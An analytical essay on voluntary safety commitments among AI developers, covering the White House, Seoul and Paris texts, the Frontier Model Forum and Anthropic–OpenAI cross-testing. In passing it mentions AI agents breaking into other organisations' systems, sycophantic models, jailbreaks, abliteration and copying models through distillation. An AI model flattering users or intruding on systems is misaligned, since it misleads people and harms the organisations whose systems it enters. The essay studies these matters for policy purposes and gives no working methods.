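# Safety Partnerships and Shared Principles Among AI Developers

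## What safety partnerships and shared principles are

Safety partnerships among AI developers are arrangements in which competing companies work together on the dangers of AI. Shared principles are statements, endorsed by several companies or their employees, about how to develop AI. Nearly all of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make. They are a form of industry self-regulation, in which companies in an industry write, and sometimes enforce, their own rules.

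A developer is a company that trains AI models. Frontier developers train frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. In the United States, the main frontier developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (whose DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, and they rent computing power to other developers. Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI gave too little weight to the risks, and the two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, are rivals.

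### Why rivals would promise together

In late 2022, OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, and two weeks later the company released ChatGPT, according to four people cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. A company in such a race may fall behind if it spends an extra month on safety tests. The delay puts it at less of a disadvantage if its rival has promised to run the same tests and each company believes the other.

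Developers also have reason to work together because a serious accident at one company would probably bring distrust and regulation on all of them. Some dangers are also too large for one company to deal with. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, which would call for defences across all of society. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also been preparing to sell shares to the public, so each has had to persuade investors that its business is sound while assuring governments that its models are not unacceptably dangerous (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A joint promise may be a fairly easy way to reassure governments.

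### Four forms of agreement

The arrangements differ in who writes the text and what happens after signing. A statement of principles sets out general aims that anyone may endorse, usually with no follow-up. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 are an early example.

Government-brokered promises tend to be more specific, and they give officials some stake in whether the companies keep them. One example is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page agreement without legal force.

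A standing industry body has members and an ongoing programme. The main one for frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.

An arrangement between two companies can be narrower and more exact. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests, and the two exchanged results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Two companies can also bind themselves by contract, though this is harder. Another plan for mutual testing reached the contract stage before OpenAI and Anthropic dropped it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost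 Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

All of these differ from a safety framework, which is one company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest abilities in that field, Axios reported. OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged that the model had reached it, and chose the response. Shared commitments can also involve safety frameworks. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, with each company writing its own.

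### The first agreements, 2016 to 2022

The Partnership on AI grew out of informal talks among research scientists at Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The companies announced it in New York on 28 September 2016, and DeepMind (2016), by then part of Google, listed its aims as better public understanding of AI and best practices on the hardest ethical questions. The new non-profit would publish research under an open licence, and its founders said they would not use it for lobbying, "for the moment at least", as eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* put it. According to BetaNews' *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*, members would contribute money and research resources, and corporate and non-corporate members would hold equal numbers of board seats. By May 2017, when the research institute Data & Society (2017) joined,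 Apple counted as a founding member, and OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union were partners. This mixed membership distinguishes the partnership from the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only companies, and Partnership on AI's *About Us* states that the organisation is not a trade group.

Members of the Partnership on AI "endeavor to uphold" its *Tenets*. In the first few, they promise to seek to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, to listen to the public, and to stay committed to open research on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI. Others sound firmer, such as opposing AI technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights, but most only commit members to try. A member could rush out a model with little testing and still truthfully say that it had sought to benefit people. Nobody could check, because the partnership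 had no power to inspect members' work, and it could not fine them either. To protect its advice, the partnership has its directors approve the general strategy but not decide what a project concludes. Partnership on AI explains that this stops them from dictating recommendations, including ones that run against the founding companies' profits. Companies are free to ignore the advice.

Two members left the partnership in 2020. Baidu, the Chinese search company and the first Chinese member, had belonged for less than two years. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned that October and wrote that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes.

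The partnership does report some effects. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* says that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on sourcing data enrichment, the human work of labelling and checking training data, in 2022, and that Meta cited its publication norms when releasing the language model OPT-175B. These are real uses of the guidance, though a company can more easily cite a norm than be constrained by it. In 2026, its tenth year, the partnership announced a public hub where organisations will report their actions and an annual report on whether those actions produce results. The annual report will therefore start from what the organisations choose to share.

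The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought together AI researchers and entrepreneurs, who discussed in breakout sessions which basic principles everyone could accept (Future of Life Institute, *FLI January 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). Two of the 23 principles bear directly on rivalry. One calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. The other, "Race Avoidance", calls for teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. A California resolution, available on LegiScan, later reprinted the list.

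Individuals endorsed the principles, so no company was formally bound by them, and there was no procedure for checking whether a team had cut corners. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, soon raised a related objection. Only two principles dealt with transparency in any detail, one on why an AI system caused harm and one on AI in judicial decisions. Hibbard thought both were much too narrow because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. I think the objection applies to statements of this kind generally, because outsiders cannot tell who is racing if companies need not disclose what they are building or how.

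In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

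No rival signed the clause, and it didn't require rivals to do anything. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Yet OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project had the right values, took safety seriously and had a good enough chance of success. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these judgments, and a company with a great deal of money at stake has a motive to decide that the other project doesn't qualify.

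The principles Altman published in April 2026 leave out the clause. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

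### How an unenforced promise might change conduct

A company may have its own reasons to keep a promise that no court would enforce, but it is hard to tell whether the promise caused its conduct. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, organisations independent of a developer that test its models or check its safety practices. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had said before the accord was signed that they were expanding such work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI was also under pressure from a California lawsuit and from incidents in which its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Crediting the accord would require evidence of how it led OpenAI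 to make the agreements.

Reputation is the most familiar route. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reported that in early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over a contract, OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal, and Anthropic's app then rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Customers seem to react to what a company stands for, at least when doing so is as easy as downloading an app. But that dispute did not concern a joint safety promise. Better evidence would be a company that broke a shared commitment, lost customers or recruits who cited the breach, and then changed course.

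Employees know more than customers do about what happens inside a company, and they can leave. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI was also rethinking its safety strategies in response to the fears of employees and others. A decision that managers reversed after employees cited the text of a promise would show that staff pressure gives the promise force. Staff pressure can also fail. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive company information.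 One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, employees at OpenAI have become less able to put pressure on the company.

Shared technical knowledge can change a company's practice without pressure, since the company may test for a danger simply because a rival has shown it how. After the 2025 exercise, Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results and had improved its tools by testing OpenAI's models. Evidence of such influence would be a dated change in a model or test that the company attributes to its partner's finding. That link is hard to establish for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. Every model in the exercise except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and OpenAI (2025) reported substantial improvement in GPT-5. But GPT-5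 launched only weeks after the tests, and OpenAI may well have been working on the problem anyway.

Companies may also behave better to keep legislators away. NPR read the White House Accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now, and CNBC noted that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". If this motive is strong, promises should cluster when a law looks likely, and effort should drop once the threat has passed. Internal documents showing that a company weighed a promise against a pending bill would be stronger evidence. The drawback for the public is that a promise that improves conduct a little may delay a law that would have improved it more.

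Finally, legislators can turn a promise into law. The accord leaves room for this, as Hindustan Times reported, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. Evidence is easier to find here because one can compare the statute's wording with the promise's, then check whether companies that never signed begin to comply. The California resolution on the Asilomar principles does not meet this test, since it put no duty on any developer. The Partnership on AI's contribution to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which the partnership dates to 2025, comes closer, though its role in the drafting does not show how much of the final text it contributed.

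### The main steps since 2023

In July 2023 leading developers made commitments at the White House, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their tests of each other's models in August 2025. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 18 September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman replied favourably. They sued under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. On 3 December they accepted their first deadlines, starting with having an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).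 Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had restricted access to the findings.

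## Who has signed, and what the texts ask of them

None of the main joint promises since 2023 carries a penalty for a company that breaks it. They differ in how exact the duties are, whether they set a deadline, and whether anyone outside the company can check that it has complied.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet is reprinted in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The companies committed to:

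- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information on managing AI risks with each other, governments, civil society and academics
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks
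- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are inappropriate
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as preventing cancer

(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy, and enough computing power, can run the model.)

Every item opens with "commit", but most name an activity without specifying how much of it a company must do. A company could meet the cybersecurity item, for example, by investing a little. The testing item is more exact because it ties testing to the release of a system. Even so, the companies did not agree which tests to run or what result would stop a release, so a company could find a serious danger, release the system anyway and still have kept its word. The last item doesn't restrain any company,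 since building and selling useful products is enough to meet it.

The scope was also narrower than it appears in the fact sheet. In the longer document behind it, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than every model then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could release a weaker model without the promised tests.

The companies took on the commitments "immediately" but set no date for completing any of them. The Associated Press noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree*, Fortune, 2023). In the same report, James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media said that many technology companies had failed to live up to past voluntary pledges. The administration treated the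 commitments as a stopgap while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation.

In September 2023 the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had made the same eight commitments. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Several of the later companies mainly sell software, data or chips, so they had less to do than OpenAI or Google to keep the promises about powerful unreleased models.

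### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments go further by including a condition under which a company must stop. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

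The other seven signatories were xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, the British government noted on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that it had added further organisations. Nvidia is among the later signatories.

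Under the text's core procedure, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it will keep risks below them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues developing and deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would fall below the threshold. If no measure can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

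Suppose a company decides that a model giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon would be intolerable. Its tests suggest that a new model can do so. The company adds filters, tests again and finds that the model no longer gives such help, so it may release the model. If the filters had failed and nothing else had worked, it would have had to hold the model back. But the company itself designs the tests, decides whether the filters are good enough and picks the threshold, which might be so high that its models never reach it.

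Companies may also change their approach later, but only if they publish the change and their reasons. A company could therefore openly loosen a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

The only real deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a framework existed by then, but judging whether a company follows it takes inside knowledge. The signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and whether the company follows its framework, so a company could comply by saying that none do. A company may also withhold information that would increase risk if released, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm, although it should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

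### What "will", "should" and "work toward" bind a company to

The strength of each commitment in the Seoul text depends largely on the verb. Companies "will" assess the risks of their models, so a company that makes no assessment has broken its promise. The assessments "should" consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". A company that ignores those results has departed from the recommendation, but it can reply that they were not appropriate in its case.

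"Aim to" and similar phrases commit a company only to making an effort. In Seoul, the companies affirmed a commitment "to work toward information sharing". A company that had shared nothing after two years could say it was still working toward that goal. The 2023 fact sheet is worded more firmly, committing companies to "sharing information", but the longer White House document also used "work toward".

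A commitment worded firmly can still require very little of a company if the company decides the details. For example, signatories "will" set thresholds, but each may choose its own.

### Promises on elections, in China and in New Delhi

Twenty companies signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with social media companies such as TikTok and X. The accord concerned realistic fake audio, images and video that imitate candidates or mislead voters about how to vote. The companies committed only to "seeking to detect" such material on their platforms and seeking to address it appropriately, not to removing it. The accord was written for the 2024 elections and named no inspector or penalty.

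In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on the risks of frontier AI. These commitments resemble the White House ones more than the Seoul ones, because they describe kinds of work and do not state when a company must hold a model back.

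In the company pledge at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, participants agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Better tests in Hindi or Tamil could reveal failures that English tests miss. The pledge did not limit the development or release of dangerous models.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed a joint text on AI safety. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency presented it as the first declaration to unite companies' commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim is generous, since sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul. The newer element is that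 states and companies both took on duties in the same document.

The most concrete new duty is for frontier developers to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" for this purpose in the version published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Covering internal use matters because a model can do damage before it is released to the public. However, the developers did not agree on when they must use these mechanisms, and copies of open-weight models on other people's computers are outside their control.

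The wording on outside evaluation is less firm. In a general passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation, but they have nothing to comply with where an authority has no such standards. The passage on developers qualifies companies' support for independent evaluation twice, first with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits few evaluators today could argue that its existing practice is enough.

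Other passages impose even weaker obligations. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but take on no specific duty to prevent it. On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, but only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage.

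The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggested that this would make models easier to compare and cut through companies' cryptic warnings. This could be the most useful part of the declaration if the signatories settle who decides what is sensitive and when the first results are due.

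The French presidency's announcement of the Paris declaration contained neither a timetable nor sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the French safety group CeSIA's criticism that the declaration lacked teeth, and also noted the absence of shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. The criticism is strong because the Paris text, unlike the Seoul commitments, has no condition under which a developer must withhold a model.

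The list of signatories took some time to settle. The seven companies cited in early reports are those whose executives took part in the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten company signatories on 9 November: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine, omitting Sakana AI without explanation. The Canadian list includes six states, and the Dutch list includes nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

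The wording varies too. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version does not. Including the word does not make anyone responsible for carrying out verification.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

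### Which developers have signed which texts

The table lists each agreement separately because a company's own account of its promises can be misleading. OpenAI, for example, has described itself as a signatory of both the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, but the signatories at Bletchley were governments. A dash means the company is not among the known signatories or members.

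| Developer | White House, 2023 | Munich, 2024 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | Other known signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | – |
| OpenAI | July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | White House Accord |
| Google | July | Yes | Yes | – | Founder | – |
| Microsoft | July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder | – |
| Amazon | July | Yes | Yes | – | Joined 2024 | – |
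| Meta | July | Yes | Yes | – | Joined 2024 | – |
| xAI | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | September | – | Added later | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | – | Yes | – | – | Chinese alliance |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – | Chinese alliance |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – | – | Chinese alliance |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The last column is incomplete for the White House Accord. It shows only one of the six signatories, OpenAI, which has publicly cited its commitments under the accord. A dash therefore does not mean that a company refused to sign.

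Ten of these thirteen developers have signed the Seoul commitments, more than have signed any other text in the table. In signing, they accepted a condition for withholding a model. The three that have not signed, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are all Chinese developers of open-weight models. A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model after releasing it, so the decision before release matters more.

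### What a checkable promise would specify

The present commitments are worded far too vaguely for an outsider to check. On protecting model weights, for example, companies committed in 2023 to "investing in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for their unreleased weights. The Seoul text repeats this almost word for word and lists "robust security controls" among the measures companies should explain in their frameworks. The Paris text has no duty to guard weights against theft, even though a thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

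An inspector checking a promise to protect model weights from theft would need to know which weights it covers, since backups, half-trained versions and copies on a cloud provider's machines are all worth stealing. The promise would also have to specify which attackers it covers, because measures that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service or an engineer who has permission to use the model. It would also need a date, a test, someone to carry out the test and a consequence for failure.

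A company might, for instance, promise the following:

- From 1 July 2027, no single employee can copy the weights of any model that has reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.
- Each year an outside firm, approved by the government, spends six weeks trying to steal those weights, starting with an ordinary engineer's access.
- The company publishes the result within 30 days, without the details that would help a real thief.
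- If the firm succeeds, the company suspends use of the model until it has fixed the weakness and the firm has failed in a second attempt.

An outsider could tell whether the company had kept most of this promise. But the company decides which models have reached the threshold, so the evaluator would also need to see the test results behind those decisions. The promise would need regular revision as attackers improve, so it may be better to specify the kind of attacker and the test, and let the company choose its defences.

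A precise commitment, such as a promise to withstand a six-week attack, exposes a company to public failure. The company can nearly always claim to have kept a vaguer promise, such as one to invest in security. Organisers who want many signatures therefore have a reason to keep the wording vague.

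## What rival companies share, and how they test each other's models

In Seoul, companies promised to work toward sharing information about the risks of their models, but the text did not set up a channel for it. Six signatories have one in the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models and, in December 2026, issued a joint statement about a dangerous discovery.

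### The Forum's money, members and reports

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations rather than charities. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to its *Our mission* page. Business associations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it.

The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Microsoft's cloud business alone takes in more than $100 billion a year, according to Ehsan. The annual report gives no staff number, but $3 million cannot pay for many specialists, so the Forum has to rely on its members' experts for much of its technical work. Four of the six board members hold posts in policy or public affairs. The board can probably agree on a text more easily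 than it could delay a model's release.

To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also requires it to:

- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them
- have safety reviews that may lead it to delay or suspend a release
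- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years

The membership criteria define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can qualify. The safety conditions are easier to meet than they look, since a company needs a review process that could delay a release but need not have delayed one. The published criteria do not cover how a member might lose its place.

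The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026. They cover topics such as how to test for dangerous abilities, where to set thresholds and how to use outside assessors. One brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another sorts biological test results into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only and those a company should keep private.

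The Frontier Model Forum noted in a technical report that by February 2026 all its members had published safety frameworks that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The members had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, so the Forum deserves little credit for their existence. But it may have made the frameworks more alike, which would make them easier to compare.

### The AI Safety Fund

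The Forum's four founding companies set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. The average grant was between $300,000 and $500,000, which is enough to build a test but not to run a laboratory for long.

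The two rounds add up to a little over $9.2 million, but the director's letter in the same annual report gives a total of more than $10 million. Grants made outside the two rounds might explain the gap. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An industry body now chooses who receives money to study its own members' products, which is a weaker arrangement for independent research.

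The grants have still produced usable tests. The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, on solving practical problems in virus experiments. A model that does well might help amateurs get past the obstacles that stop them in the laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the questions. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. In late 2025 it was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

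### What happens to a shared finding

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share sensitive information with each other. The Forum had earlier tried something simpler. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, or techniques for getting a model to bypass its safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

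The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or harmful material planted in its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

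Suppose a tester at Google finds a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The finding belongs to the first category, so Google may share it with the other members, though it doesn't have to because the agreement is voluntary. If it does, Microsoft could try the jailbreak on its own models, train them to resist it and add it to the attacks its filters look for.

The agreement also limits what Microsoft may do with the finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including evaluations, safeguards and safety research. Using Google's finding to make a product more attractive would break the terms. The limit protects Google, which might otherwise hesitate to tell a competitor anything about how its models behave. But Google would struggle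 to detect a breach, since it cannot see how Microsoft trains its models.

Ordinary product plans and training methods do not fit any of the categories of shared information, and the Forum has built legal and technical protections for members' intellectual property. Developers outside the Forum receive nothing under the agreement, even if a jailbreak that members have shared also works on their models. In February 2026 the Forum planned to pilot sharing with other frontier companies, but three months later it still described this as future work and was still exploring how to share with governments.

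The channel also doesn't replace a duty to report accidents. In slides for a workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It reasons that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem might oblige them to tell a regulator too. That is probably true, and a good reason to keep the two systems separate. But the public then needs both, because all six companies may know about a jailbreak that no government knows about.

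The results so far are hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum announced in its *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 that its members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

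It did not describe any of these improvements. Outsiders cannot tell how many findings the members exchanged, whether some members only received them, how long a warning took to arrive, or whether a company withheld its most embarrassing discovery. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that compares developers' safety practices, had already found the details of how the agreement was implemented and used unclear. Keeping a working jailbreak secret is sensible, but the Forum could publish yearly totals, or an account of an old flaw that every member has fixed, without helping an attacker.

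### Detecting copied models

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation, according to people familiar with the effort, cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but these three object to outsiders doing it in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

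Someone trying to copy a model might ask it to solve thousands of hard problems and write out its reasoning, then train a new model on the answers. They might also ask it to correct a piece of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes these methods and notes that each also has innocent uses. Because a single request reveals very little about whether someone is copying, companies have to look for patterns across many requests. Sharing what they find could help them recognise a copier who moves to a second company after the first has blocked them.

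The safety argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the new model's weights, the original developer cannot monitor or block its use. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the United States also dealt with this kind of copying (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

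The commercial argument is easier to quantify. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings, cited in the report that Hindustan Times carried. Chinese open-weight models are also cheaper to use, and their makers compete for the same customers.

Either motive would lead the companies to act in much the same way, so their conduct does not show which matters more to them. But the safety argument is much stronger for a copied model that can find flaws in a power company's software than for one that has learned to read charts, which is mostly a commercial threat. The argument also depends on the copier not adding adequate safeguards of its own. DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic accuse of distillation, has signed the Chinese alliance's safety commitments,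 although signing them does not show that its safeguards work. As of April, the three American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

I think the commercial motive would have been enough to start this cooperation, so the cooperation is weak evidence that the companies would help each other when doing so cost them money. The public may still benefit, at least if the companies stop dangerous abilities from being copied, but that is uncertain too. Doubts about what antitrust law allows have limited the sharing, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient.

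### The tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in mid-2025 produced far more public detail than the Forum has. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Each company gave the other special access to its models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and relaxed some of the usual filters. This was important because a filter that blocks a dangerous question also hides how the model would have answered it.

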